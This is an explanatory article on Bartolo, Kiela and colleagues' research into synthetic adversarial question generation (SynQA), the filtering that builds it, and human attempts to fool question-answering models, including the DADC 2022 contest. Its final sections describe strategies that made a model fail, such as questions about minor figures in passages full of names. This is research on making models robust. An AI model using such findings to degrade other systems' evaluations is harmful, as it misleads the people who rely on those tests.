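# Douwe Kiela and Max Bartolo on synthetic adversarial data and annotation assistants

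## What problem were Kiela and Bartolo trying to solve?

Synthetic adversarial data and generative annotation assistants are two techniques for building the training sets of question-answering systems. Both grew out of adversarial data collection, in which people write questions that a model gets wrong, and both aim to get more out of that costly human work. Max Bartolo, Douwe Kiela and four co-authors described them in two papers. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo, Thrush et al., 2021), they trained a question generator on adversarial questions written by people and added its output to a model's training data. In *Models in the Loop* (preprint December 2021, final version 2022), they gave such a generator to the human writers, who could accept, edit or ignore its suggestions.

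The six are Bartolo, Tristan Thrush, Robin Jia, Sebastian Riedel, Pontus Stenetorp and Kiela. Bartolo, of University College London, is first author of both papers and was an intern at Facebook AI Research during most of the synthetic-data study. Kiela, then at the Facebook laboratory, is last author of both, a position usually given to a team's senior member. In the slides for a 2022 talk, *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, Kiela credits the work to "Max Bartolo et al." and calls himself "just the conduit" for his collaborators' projects. He later co-founded the startup Contextual AI. He is among the staff moving from there to Google DeepMind, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026).

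### Extractive question answering and its shortcuts

In extractive question answering, a model receives a passage and a question and marks the span of words in the passage that answers the question. For example, a passage about the Boston Bruins ice hockey team in *Models in the Loop* describes how the captain, Zdeno Chara, fired the hardest shot then on record in 2009, at 105.4 mph. For the question "How fast was Chara's shot?", the model should mark "105.4 mph". Its answers are easy to score automatically because it can only select words from the passage.

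The usual score is F1, a measure of word overlap. Let P be the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the correct answer, and R the share of words in the correct answer that the model's answer includes. Then

F1 = 100 × 2PR / (P + R).

If the correct answer is "New York" and the model marks "New York City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 80%. The same answer scores 0 on exact match, a stricter measure.

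The standard benchmark for the task is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, released in 2016. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote its questions about Wikipedia passages, and its training set has nearly 88,000 questions. By 2020, RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on a large body of text, reached an F1 of 93.6 on SQuAD's validation questions.

Scores like that overstate how well the models read. In the Chara question, a model that has only learned to pair "how fast" with a speed will find the right span, because the passage reports the speed of only one shot. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) list several such cues, including word frequency and repetition of the passage's wording in the question. They found that the longest run of words a SQuAD question shares with its passage averages three words.

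Such cues fail when someone disturbs them. In 2017 Jia, later one of the six, and Percy Liang used an algorithm called AddSent to add a distracting sentence to each passage. Wang and Bansal (2018) recount in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* that many published SQuAD models lost over half their F1. Retraining the models on AddSent's output helped little. People can devise more varied attacks than a fixed algorithm, which produces only one kind.

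### Asking people to fool the model

Adversarial data collection puts that inventiveness to work against a live model, the "model in the loop". With small variations the procedure runs as follows:

1. A worker reads a passage, writes a question about it and highlights the correct answer.
2. The model answers the same question at once, and the worker sees the result.
3. Software compares the two answers. If their F1 falls below 40, the model counts as fooled and the worker earns a bonus.
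4. Other workers check that the question is valid and the highlighted answer correct.

The threshold of 40 prevents workers from getting credit for beating the model when its answer differs only slightly from theirs. For example, if the model answers "New York City" instead of "New York", its answer still counts as correct.

*Beat the AI* used a harsher version. It paid no bonus and kept only the questions that fooled the model, so workers had to keep trying until they succeeded. The resulting dataset, AdversarialQA, has 36,000 questions in three equal parts, each named after the model its writers had to beat: BiDAF, an older neural network; BERT, a pre-trained language model; and RoBERTa, a stronger pre-trained model. All three were trained for the task on SQuAD.

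The table gives the F1 of RoBERTa on test questions after training on different mixtures, with the scores of non-expert people for comparison.

| Training data | SQuAD | BiDAF subset | BERT subset | RoBERTa subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| SQuAD and the RoBERTa subset | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD and all three subsets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
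| People | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

So a model can learn from questions it once got wrong without doing worse on SQuAD. The copy of RoBERTa that the workers had faced scored only 5.9 on these questions, while copies that differed from it only in their random starting point and the order of their training examples averaged 26.7. Some of the weaknesses the workers found were therefore specific to that copy, which makes 26.7 the fair baseline for the gains.

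The gains also depend on the mix of training data. Questions that fool a stronger model look less like the ones people ordinarily write. When RoBERTa trained on only 10,000 adversarial questions, its SQuAD score fell as the adversary got stronger: 80.0 with questions written against BiDAF, 75.1 with BERT and 72.1 with RoBERTa. Training on the same number of SQuAD questions gave 82.8.

AdversarialQA became the first round of the question-answering task on Dynabench, a web platform for this kind of data collection. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) presented the platform in *Dynabench* as a replacement for fixed tests. In its "dynamic" collection, people look for a model's errors, researchers train a stronger model on what they find, and people then look for errors in the new model. For the next round of question answering, the team had people look for errors in a RoBERTa model trained on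 both SQuAD and AdversarialQA, and it was already planning to use machine-generated questions to strengthen later models. *Models in the Loop* adapted the platform's interface for its own experiments.

### The price of a good question

Questions that beat a model become harder to collect as models improve. In *Beat the AI*, workers' attempts beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. A batch of up to five questions took them a little over nine minutes on average against BiDAF and between eleven and twelve against the other two. The questions also became harder for people. When three new readers tried each question, at least one of them matched the writer's answer for 88% of the BiDAF subset but only 83% of the RoBERTa subset. The project cost about 27,000 dollars, a modest sum for a research dataset, but it produced only 30,000 training questions, about a third as many as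 SQuAD has.

By the time of *Models in the Loop*, the model was much harder to fool, partly because the team had strengthened it with the synthetic questions from the earlier study. Unaided workers produced a valid question that fooled it only 1.86% of the time, and each success took about 81 minutes of work. Part of the drop from 44% comes from a change in rules. Workers now earned a bonus for fooling the model but could submit questions that failed to, and checkers vetted every question before it counted. The softer rule also kept each attempt short, with a median of 61.5 seconds per question, compared with 57.2 when there was no model to fool.

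### Whether the data repay the effort

Collecting adversarial questions is worth the extra effort only if a model learns more from them than from ordinary ones. Researchers disagreed about this while the two studies were under way, and Kiela co-wrote the papers that gave the main evidence on each side.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to three groups. One group tried to fool the model BERT, another tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model in the loop. All three worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia extracts and earned the same base pay of 75 cents per five questions, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. Over seven months, 984 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions, and the study cost about $50,000.

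The team left most of these out of the final comparison because it wanted training sets with the same number of questions on each passage. For each passage on which workers had fooled the model at least once, the team counted the questions that fooled it. It then chose that many questions for each of three sets: the questions that fooled the model, a random sample of everything the adversarial group had written about the passage, and a random sample from the standard group. For BERT, each set had about 11,300 questions.

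Models trained on adversarial data mostly did better on adversarial tests. RoBERTa scored an F1 of 32.2 on AdversarialQA's RoBERTa subset after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 23.4 after training on standard ones. The pattern reversed on MRQA, twelve question-answering datasets that cover other kinds of text, such as news and biomedical articles. BERT did significantly better with standard data on nine of them, by more than ten points of exact match on six of those. One exception was DROP, where adversarial data often gave better results and whose makers had also used an adversarial model.

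Much of the drop in F1 from training on adversarial questions came from discarding those that failed to fool the model, as the protocol behind AdversarialQA required. On HotpotQA, one of the twelve datasets, BERT's F1 was 57.9 after training with standard questions, 54.4 with a random sample from the adversarial group and 43.2 with only the questions that fooled the model. For RoBERTa, the figures were 68.7, 67.7 and 63.3. Adding the study's original 23,100 training questions to the mixture narrowed the gap on several datasets.

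Kaushik and colleagues point to the workers' incentives as the cause. Workers learn what the model is good at and stop asking about it. Among the validation questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in a standard set of the same size. A model trained on such a set gets little practice with dates. They propose, as one remedy, giving workers a starting question and asking them to edit it until the model fails, which is close to what the annotation assistant would do.

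Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that a single round was too short a trial. They moved to natural language inference, the task of judging whether a sentence follows from a given text, and used only ten paragraphs so that they could run 20 rounds. In one condition, workers wrote against a model that the team retrained after every round; in another, against a model that never changed; and in the third, without a model. Each condition produced 11,000 sentences. Researchers in the field then wrote about 1,000 test sentences on the same ten paragraphs, without a model in the loop.

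Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained against a constantly updated adversary made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. Each adversarial example cost roughly twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues thought the extra expense was worthwhile because ordinary data had stopped helping much by then.

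The two results conflict less than they seem to. Wallace and colleagues tested new sentences about familiar paragraphs, while the MRQA comparison used unfamiliar text throughout. When Wallace's group tried their models on outside datasets, the three kinds of training data performed about equally well, and none improved on the original model. Neither study found that adversarial data help a model handle new kinds of text in general. The question-answering study found harm, and the inference study found neither benefit nor harm. In both studies, ordinary data worked better when collection was brief. It remains open whether many rounds of collection over a wide range of passages would extend the benefit to new kinds of text, and testing this would cost much more than either study.

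A smaller comparison in *Models in the Loop* found the reverse of the randomised study's result on MRQA. With 2,000 questions of each kind and no assistant, adversarial data gave an F1 of 58.8 and standard data gave 52.0. Bartolo and colleagues note that the advantage of adversarial data tends to be larger when data are scarce. That fits poorly with the early rounds on the ten paragraphs, where data were scarce and standard data did better. The experiments differ in task, passages and model in the loop, and any of these could explain the conflict. A fair reading in 2022 was that adversarial questions reliably help against other adversarial questions, and that their wider value depends on details nobody had yet identified.

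Because the benefit was uncertain, a lower price mattered even more. Kiela's slides present the research programme as two questions. How much can a model improve if another model, trained on questions that people wrote, replaces people as the adversary? And can such a model help people fool question-answering models?

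## How did they generate adversarial questions by machine?

The generator in the 2021 study works in four stages. It picks a passage, picks a span of the passage as the answer, writes a question to fit that answer, and then checks the pair, sometimes replacing the answer. Choosing the answer before writing the question ensures that every question has a label, which a training set needs.

Earlier work had used the same general method. In *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019) trained one model to mark likely answers, a second to write questions for them and a third to answer those questions. Given a passage about baseball's first World Series, their system picked the answer "1903" and wrote "when did the red sox first go to the world series". It kept the pair because the third model also answered "1903". In *Training Question Answering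 Models From Synthetic Data*, Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020) followed the same steps, with the language model GPT-2 writing the questions. Both groups wanted large numbers of ordinary questions, whereas Bartolo's team wanted hard ones and so trained the generator on questions that people had written to fool a model. The team then had to rethink the final check, because a check that suits ordinary questions rejects many hard ones.

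### Choosing passages

Most of the experiments used the Wikipedia passages in SQuAD's training set. AdversarialQA also used SQuAD passages, so the team already knew which spans several groups of people had chosen as answers in each passage, and the second stage learns from those choices.

To build a larger dataset, the team added other Wikipedia passages. Any text repeated from the test sets would have inflated later scores, so the team removed every new passage that shared a run of eight words with a test passage. Only 0.3% of the new passages did.

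A SQuAD passage about the Master, a villain in the television series *Doctor Who*, can serve as an example for the rest of the process. Derek Jacobi re-introduces the character in the 2007 episode "Utopia", John Simm takes over the role during that story, and by 2014 the Master has become a woman called Missy, played by Michelle Gomez.

### Choosing answers

A passage of 100 words contains 5,050 possible spans, and few of them would make sensible answers. Standard language tools can list the names or noun phrases, and either list would include "Derek Jacobi". But people also ask about dates, descriptions and whole clauses, and the answers they choose often overlap. In the *Doctor Who* passage, "2007" answers a question about the year, and "the 2007 episode 'Utopia'" answers a question about where the character returned. A method that tags each word only as inside or outside an answer cannot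 mark both phrases separately.

Bartolo and colleagues therefore designed a component that judges every span separately. They called it self-attention labelling, after the mechanism by which a language model compares each word in a text with every other. RoBERTa first reads the passage. The new component then turns its output into two lists of numbers for each word, one describing the word as a possible start of an answer and the other describing it as a possible end. (Strictly, the model works with tokens, which may be pieces of words.) For the span that starts at word i and ends at word j, the probability that it is a good answer is

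p(a_ij | c) = sigmoid( Σₖ s_ik e_kj / √d ).

Here c is the passage, a_ij is the span, s_ik is the k-th number describing word i as a start, and e_kj is the k-th number describing word j as an end. The formula multiplies the two lists of d numbers entry by entry and adds the products, so the total is high when the start and end fit each other. Dividing by √d keeps the totals from growing just because the lists are long. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the result into a probability. Suppose d is 64 and the products for "Derek Jacobi" add up to 16. Dividing by 8 gives 2, and the sigmoid of 2 is 0.88. If the products for "Jacobi provided" add up to −8, the probability is 0.27. The component accepts spans above 0.5, so it would accept "Derek Jacobi" and reject "Jacobi provided".

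Because each span has its own probability, accepting "2007" does not lower the probability of the longer phrase that contains it. Alberti and colleagues had instead made the probabilities of all spans in a passage add up to one, so raising one span's probability lowered the total left for the others. But they had already found it "critical" to score the start and end of a span together. Without a question, a passage has many good starts and many good ends, and a model that scores them separately might pair the start "Derek" with the end "Simm" and select everything in between.

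Bartolo's team trained the component on the answers that people had chosen in SQuAD and AdversarialQA. They gave these answers extra weight because they are rare among all possible spans, and they ruled out spans that were too long. On test passages the component reached an F1 of 33.7. F1 here measures how well the set of proposed spans matches the set that people chose, unlike the F1 used to score answers to questions. The best alternative, a language model that wrote out likely answers, reached 28.6. Most of the improvement came from finding more of the human answers, 44.2% compared with 31.3%. The component's F1 is low partly because annotators wrote only a limited number of questions per passage, so a reasonable span that nobody asked about counts as a mistake.

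### Writing questions

For the third stage, the team used BART, a language model that takes one text as input and generates another. They fine-tuned it on human-written examples to generate each question from its passage and answer. It could then generate a question for any answer in any passage.

The choice of examples made a visible difference. For the answer "Derek Jacobi", generators with different training data wrote the following questions.

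| Generator's training data | Question for the answer "Derek Jacobi" |
|---|---|
| 10,000 SQuAD questions | Who portrayed the Master in the 2007 episode "Utopia"? |
| BiDAF subset of AdversarialQA | Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor? |
| BERT subset | Who played the Master in the 2007 episode "Utopia"? |
| RoBERTa subset | Who was the first actor to play the Master? |
| All of AdversarialQA | Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm? |
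| 10,000 SQuAD questions and all of AdversarialQA | Who re-introduced the character of the Master? |

The SQuAD-trained generator copied the episode and year from the sentence containing the answer, which makes the question easy to match to its source. The generator trained on all of AdversarialQA produced a question that requires a comparison, so a model has to work out the order of events. The last question in the table is short and plain, but the sentence about Jacobi mentions only "the character", and the reader has to read further to learn that this is the Master.

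The question in the BiDAF row fails in the typical way: it is fluent, but "Derek Jacobi" does not answer it. Jacobi came before Simm, and Simm played the Master during the Tenth Doctor's time, not the Doctor himself. The question in the RoBERTa row is doubtful too, since a character whom Jacobi re-introduced must have appeared before. Adversarial questions tend to depend on such details, and a generator can imitate their style without getting the details right.

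The team checked 30 questions from each generator by hand. The generator trained on both SQuAD and AdversarialQA produced 28 valid questions (93.3%), and the one trained on AdversarialQA alone produced 23 (76.7%). A difference this small could be chance, but it fits the idea that simpler examples help a generator learn to match questions to answers.

Bartolo and colleagues chose the mixture for the rest of the study and described it as consistently the best source of training data, but their results contain an exception. On the RoBERTa subset, which has the hardest human questions, question-answering models reached a higher F1 when trained on questions from the generator that used only AdversarialQA (33.3, compared with 28.8 for the mixture). That generator's questions had more errors, but the last stage of the process removes or corrects many errors, so the generator may have been worth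 testing further.

The method of choosing words mattered less. The team compared beam search, which looks for the most probable questions, with random sampling, which gives more varied ones. Sampling did slightly better, but beam search was about twice as fast, and they used it for the large datasets.

### Filtering and relabelling

Most earlier systems handled mismatched answers with the roundtrip check from the 1903 example, in which a separate model answers the question and the system discards the pair if the two answers differ. Alberti and colleagues examined a small sample by hand and found that 39% of the 46 examples that passed were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that failed. The check therefore improved the data but also discarded some good questions.

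That loss is tolerable for ordinary questions, because a generator can always produce more, but it defeats the purpose of generating adversarial ones. A question that a model gets wrong may have a bad label, or it may be a good question that the model cannot yet answer, which is the kind the team wanted. A strict roundtrip check discards both and leaves a training set of questions that models can already answer.

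Bartolo's team replaced the single checking model with six, which differed in their random starting points. Copies of a model trained in this way make different mistakes, as the AdversarialQA project had found. The team then applied this rule to each question:

1. If at least five of the six models give the intended answer, keep the pair.
2. Otherwise, if at least two models agree with each other, keep the question but replace the answer with theirs.
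3. If no two models agree, discard the pair.

The votes below are invented, as is the second question. The intended answer is "Derek Jacobi" in each case.

| Question | Votes of the six models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who re-introduced the character of the Master? | Five for Derek Jacobi, one for John Simm | Keep the pair |
| Who took over the role during "Utopia"? | Four for John Simm, one for Derek Jacobi, one for Michelle Gomez | Change the answer to John Simm |
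| Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor? | Six different spans | Discard the pair |

A roundtrip check would have thrown out the second question, although the question is good and only its label was wrong. The third question has no answer in the passage, and the scattered votes are a sign of that.

The first threshold is less strict than it looks. Suppose four models answer "Derek Jacobi" and the other two give different answers. The pair fails the first step, but if the new label comes from the largest group of votes, the second step gives it the same answer again. In practice, the rule comes close to a simple vote that discards a question only when no two models agree. Two votes out of six are also weak evidence. Models of the same design share weaknesses, and when the same distraction misleads two of them, the rule can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

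The voting rule kept nearly 529,000 of the 566,730 generated pairs, while a strict version of the roundtrip check, in which all six models had to give the intended answer, kept about 250,000. The best results came from combining the voting rule with a minimum confidence for the answers chosen in the second stage.

Later work with stronger generators often kept the simpler check. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 writes a question and answer, then answers the question again without seeing its first answer. The pair is kept only if the two answers match, and the study accepts that this may discard some good examples. *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant* (2025) still describes generating too many questions and then filtering them as common practice, and lists roundtrip consistency as one way to filter. Neither paper aimed to produce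 questions that models get wrong, so the discarded examples mattered less.

### Training on synthetic questions alone

To measure the effect of filtering, the team trained RoBERTa only on synthetic questions. The best filter raised the model's F1 on the RoBERTa subset of AdversarialQA from 32.4 to 45.9.

Some of the smaller differences between filters may be noise. One filter discarded questions to which the generator had assigned a low probability. It removed only 5 of the 566,730 pairs, yet F1 on the RoBERTa subset changed by 2.0 points. Five questions are very unlikely to have caused that change, so two training runs on nearly identical data can probably differ by about that much. The best filter's gain of 13.5 points is too large to be explained by this variation. The 4.5-point difference between the two generators is harder to judge.

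Human-written questions remained better training data, even though the generator could produce far more questions than people had written. The best model trained only on synthetic questions practically matched a model trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA when both were tested on SQuAD, but it scored 2.2 points lower on the BiDAF subset, 6.6 lower on the BERT subset and 8.3 lower on the RoBERTa subset. The gap grows with the strength of the model that the human writers had to beat, so the generator reproduced ordinary questions well but was least successful with the most difficult ones.

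The "synthetic alone" result still depends indirectly on human data. The generator learned from about 40,000 human-written questions, the answer selector learned from human choices, and the six voting models also trained on human data. Whenever the voting models replaced an answer, they passed on some of what they had learned, so part of the voting rule's benefit may come from their knowledge rather than from removing errors. The experiment shows how much of the value of human data the synthetic data retains, but it gives no reason to think the process could start without any human data.

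### SynQA and the two-stage training

The finished dataset, SynQA, has 314,811 questions on passages from SQuAD's training set. That is more than ten times the 30,000 human-written adversarial questions available for training. A larger version, SynQA-Ext, adds about 1.5 million questions on the other Wikipedia passages.

More passages bring new subjects, but every question still comes from the same generator. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues later called this a weakness because the examples have limited variety without further human input. They added that synthetic questions that help one model are not guaranteed to help a stronger one, or to remain useful in later rounds of collection.

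The synthetic questions did not match human data by themselves, so the team trained models on them first and then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA together. Alberti and colleagues had used the same order, which suits data of unequal quality because the model sees a wide range of questions first and finishes with the more reliable labels. If the two sources were mixed, the 1.8 million questions of SynQA-Ext would outnumber the roughly 118,000 human-written ones by about fifteen to one. The team's model card for the SynQA-Ext version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists about one pass through the synthetic data, followed by two through the human data.

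## Did the synthetic questions make models harder to fool?

Adding the synthetic SynQA questions to RoBERTa's training roughly halved the rate at which paid crowdworkers could fool it. The improvement on fixed sets of test questions was more modest, and a stronger base model gained less from the synthetic data. Skilled attackers could still fool a model trained this way about half the time.

### Scores on fixed tests

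Bartolo and colleagues compared four versions of RoBERTa. They trained one only on SQuAD and another on both SQuAD and AdversarialQA. They trained the other two first on SynQA or the larger SynQA-Ext, then on the human-written questions in SQuAD and AdversarialQA. The table gives each model's F1 on AdversarialQA's test questions, averaged over repeated training runs.

| Training data | BiDAF subset | BERT subset | RoBERTa subset | Mean of the three |
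|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 44.6 |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 63.9 |
| The same, after SynQA | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 67.4 |
| The same, after SynQA-Ext | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.6 |

The human-written adversarial questions produced most of the improvement, raising the mean by 19.3 points. The synthetic ones added another 3.5 or 3.7 points. Their effect was largest on the RoBERTa subset, the hardest of the three, but the best model still scored almost 16 points below non-expert people there.

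AdversarialQA is a favourable test for this method, because the generator learned from the same kind of question. The twelve MRQA datasets are a harder test, and the synthetic data improved results on nine of them. That count alone is suggestive at best, because nine or more would improve about 7% of the time if each dataset were equally likely to go up or down by chance. The result doesn't contradict the randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues, in which models trained on adversarial questions did worse than models trained on ordinary ones on most of the MRQA datasets. That study replaced one kind of question with the other, whereas Bartolo's team added synthetic questions to a mixture that already contained all of SQuAD.

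The team also used CheckList, a suite of short tests built from templates, each aimed at a single skill such as comparing two people or working out whom a pronoun refers to. For example, a model might be told that Anna is older than Maria and asked who is younger. Averaged over skills, the model trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA failed 22.4% of the time, compared with 20.7% with SynQA and 19.3% with SynQA-Ext. On some skills, though, the models with synthetic data failed more often than the model without it. The synthetic questions imitate adversarial ones, so they exercise whatever skills those happen to exercise, and there is no particular reason to expect an even improvement across skills.

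### The test with crowdworkers

A fixed test can't show whether people would find new weaknesses in the improved model, so Bartolo's team had people try to fool the models directly. They randomly assigned each crowdworker to one model, which matters because people differ greatly in how good they are at fooling models. Between 30 and 40 people worked on each model and wrote 705 to 820 questions for it. Workers earned 20 cents per question, plus another 50 cents if it fooled the model and later passed a check by experts.

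The measure was the validated model error rate: the share of a person's questions that the model got wrong and that a checker confirmed as valid. Without the check, a worker could "fool" the model with an unanswerable question or a wrong answer of their own. The team calculated the rate for each person and then took the average over people. If person i wrote qᵢ questions and eᵢ of them were validated model errors, then for n people

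average rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ (eᵢ / qᵢ).

Averaging the annotators' individual rates can give a very different result from pooling all their questions. Suppose one annotator writes 90 questions and fools the model with 9 of them, while another writes 10 and fools it with 5. Their individual rates are 10% and 50%, which average to 30%, but the pooled rate is only 14%. Averaging over people prevents one prolific worker from deciding the result, but it also gives someone who wrote very few questions as much weight as someone who wrote a hundred.

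The model trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA was fooled at an average rate of 17.6%. The rate fell to 8.8% with SynQA and to 12.3% with SynQA-Ext.

These percentages look low beside the F1 scores in the table because they count every question the crowdworkers wrote, including the many easy ones that a person tries before finding a hard one. AdversarialQA contains only questions that had already fooled some model.

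### Two headline figures from two models

The study's abstract gives two main results, a gain of 3.7 F1 on AdversarialQA and a fall from 17.6% to 8.8% in how often people fooled the model. These results come from different models, though a reader would naturally assume they describe one. SynQA-Ext gained 3.7 points on average, and people fooled it 12.3% of the time. SynQA gained 3.5 points, and people fooled it 8.8% of the time. The difference in F1 is small, but the human test shows that the model with the best scores on fixed test sets was not the one people found hardest to fool.

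This evidence is probably too weak to conclude that the extra 1.5 million questions did harm. Bartolo and colleagues give no error bars for the averaged rates, and each person's rate is based on only about twenty questions. Suppose the individual rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is a guess but a reasonable one, and 35 people attacked each model. The standard error of each average would be 15/√35, or about 2.5 points, and the standard error of a difference between two averages would be about 3.6. The 8.8-point difference between SynQA and the model without synthetic data would then be about two and a half standard errors, which would seldom happen by chance. The 3.5-point difference between SynQA and SynQA-Ext would be about one standard error, which would often happen by chance.

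Training on five or six times as many synthetic questions from the same generator did not visibly make models harder to fool in the human test, and it raised two of the three AdversarialQA scores by less than a point. This fits the team's later worry that the generator's output lacks variety.

The payment scheme also limits what the test can show. At an error rate of 8.8%, a worker facing the SynQA model would earn 20 cents per question in base pay and an average of 4.4 cents in bonuses. To maximise hourly pay, a worker would do better to write questions quickly than to think hard about the model's weaknesses. Workers tested all the models on the same terms, so the comparison between them is fair, but the 8.8% rate was measured with people who had little reason to persist.

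### A stronger base model

The team also tried ELECTRA, another pre-trained language model. ELECTRA trained without synthetic data performed about as well as RoBERTa trained with it, so changing the base model helped about as much as adding the synthetic data. Adding synthetic data to ELECTRA's training raised its F1 by another 0.4 on the BiDAF subset, 2.2 on the BERT subset and 3.0 on the RoBERTa subset.

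That is an average gain of 1.9 points, about half of RoBERTa's, and it comes from a single training run. In the team's filtering experiments, two runs on almost identical data differed by 2.0 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be noise and the larger gains are only moderately convincing. The results are consistent with the method helping less as the base model improves, but two base models are too few to establish a trend. Both also date from around 2020, so they provide little evidence about later systems.

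Comparing the two base models is complicated because people wrote AdversarialQA to defeat BERT and RoBERTa, but not ELECTRA. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied how much the choice of target model matters. Most of their experiments used automatic filtering instead of human writers. They took an ordinary test set and one "adversary" model, trained many weak classifiers on that model's internal representation of each example, and removed the examples that the classifiers usually got right, repeating this until few easy examples remained. They did this with 18 different adversaries, each time testing a range of models on the remaining examples.

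Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder tests. On MNLI, a standard dataset for natural language inference, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, and a model did especially badly when the test-builders had used a version of it as the adversary. The filter also tended to keep examples on which human annotators disagreed, so a disproportionate share of the test questions had contestable answers.

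Phang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the change in the models' ranking may be noise, because a few lucky answers can change the order when every model scores close to chance. Their evidence on AdversarialQA is weaker. They found that it was harder for all models and seemed to be even harder for the model its writers had tried to fool, but they thought there were too few such datasets to draw strong conclusions. If the effect is real, some of ELECTRA's apparent advantage over RoBERTa comes from how the test was made.

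Samuel Bowman, one of the four, was more critical in the abstract of his talk, printed in *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022). He calls it "essentially impossible" to build usable fixed benchmarks by adversarial collection, because the method can skew the mix of questions and arbitrarily penalise models that resemble the adversary. He accepts it for gathering training data and for live head-to-head comparisons between models. By that standard, the crowdworker test is the better of the two main results, because each model faced questions written against it and none had the advantage of a test aimed at a rival.

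### What skilled attackers could do

The same workshop ran a contest that shows how much the result depends on who is attacking. Bartolo was one of the workshop's general chairs, and Kiela was on its advisory committee. Each team tried to write 100 questions that a question-answering model would get wrong. A team from the University of Texas at Austin, with members from linguistics, computer science and other departments, reported that 62% of its questions fooled the model. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team approached the task.

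The Texas team does not name the model it faced, but the model's identity is fairly clear. The contest ran on Dynabench, against what the rules called the current best question-answering model. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), who entered the same contest, cite the 2021 synthetic-data study as the model's source in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. Bartolo, in his notes to that study's code, *improving-qa-model-robustness*, identifies the opponent in Dynabench's third round of question answering as ELECTRA trained with SynQA. So the Texas team almost certainly beat a model with both the stronger base and the synthetic training. That model has an F1 of 94.8 on SQuAD's validation questions, according to its model card, *mbartolo/electra-large-synqa*.

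The 62% is an unvalidated rate, which Kovatchev and colleagues reported before an expert had checked the questions. The team with the highest rate after that check was to win the contest. Their abstract in Bartolo, Kirk and colleagues' *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022) still includes the words "pending validation". The DADC Workshop programme lists the team among three that presented their work but gives no scores, and the organisers do not seem to have published the final figure.

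Checking could have raised or lowered the fooling rate. Dynabench accepts a model's answer if it shares enough words with the correct one, so it sometimes misses a real mistake. Romero Diaz and colleagues asked what a film producer was working on. The correct answer was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, but the model passed by giving the title of the first film. The platform counted 45 of their 100 questions as clearly fooling the model. They judged that another 10 had also fooled it and that 2 further "successes" were their own errors in marking the answer.

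Even with a generous allowance for invalid questions, these rates are far above any the crowdworkers achieved. In *Models in the Loop*, 1.86% of unaided crowdworkers' questions fooled an ELECTRA model trained with SynQA. Much of the difference is due to the rules. According to the DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), teams could practise against the model as often as they liked, from separate accounts, and the organisers promised not to change it before the contest. Only the 100 official questions counted. Crowdworkers had no such uncounted practice, so their failed experiments lowered their rate.

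Both teams also skipped passages that looked unpromising, and the Texas team wrote several questions about the good ones. They took five to ten minutes per passage, working alone or in groups of up to about ten. Romero Diaz and colleagues recorded exact times. Their solo sessions took about 11 minutes per question, compared with roughly one minute for the crowdworkers in *Models in the Loop*. But they spent only about 26 minutes per success, while the crowdworkers spent 81. If most of those successes were valid, the slow, careful attackers needed less time for each valid question, though they presumably wouldn't have cost less in wages.

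The two teams disagree about whether working in groups helps. Kovatchev and colleagues had the impression that larger groups did better because their members made different kinds of guesses about the model's behaviour. Romero Diaz and colleagues found that pairs needed about 46 minutes of combined working time per success, while groups of three needed 74. Pairs fooled the model slightly more often than individuals, 19 times in 37 compared with 21 in 49, but these samples are too small to settle the question.

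### Which weaknesses remained

Before the contest, the Texas team tested the model on a long list of linguistic and reasoning difficulties. It did well on most of them. Only a few strategies fooled it more than half the time, and the team concentrated on the promising ones. The 62% error rate therefore applies to questions the team selected for their difficulty, after learning which kinds tended to fool the model.

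Some of the successful questions exploited patterns in how the model answered. Given a "who" question, it reliably picked a person, but it favoured whoever was most prominent in the passage or was named near words repeated from the question. It often chose the wrong person when asked about a minor figure in a passage full of names. It would even answer questions unrelated to the passage. Given a passage about the Texas coloniser Stephen Austin and a question about a Golden Globe award for acting, it replied that Austin had won the award.

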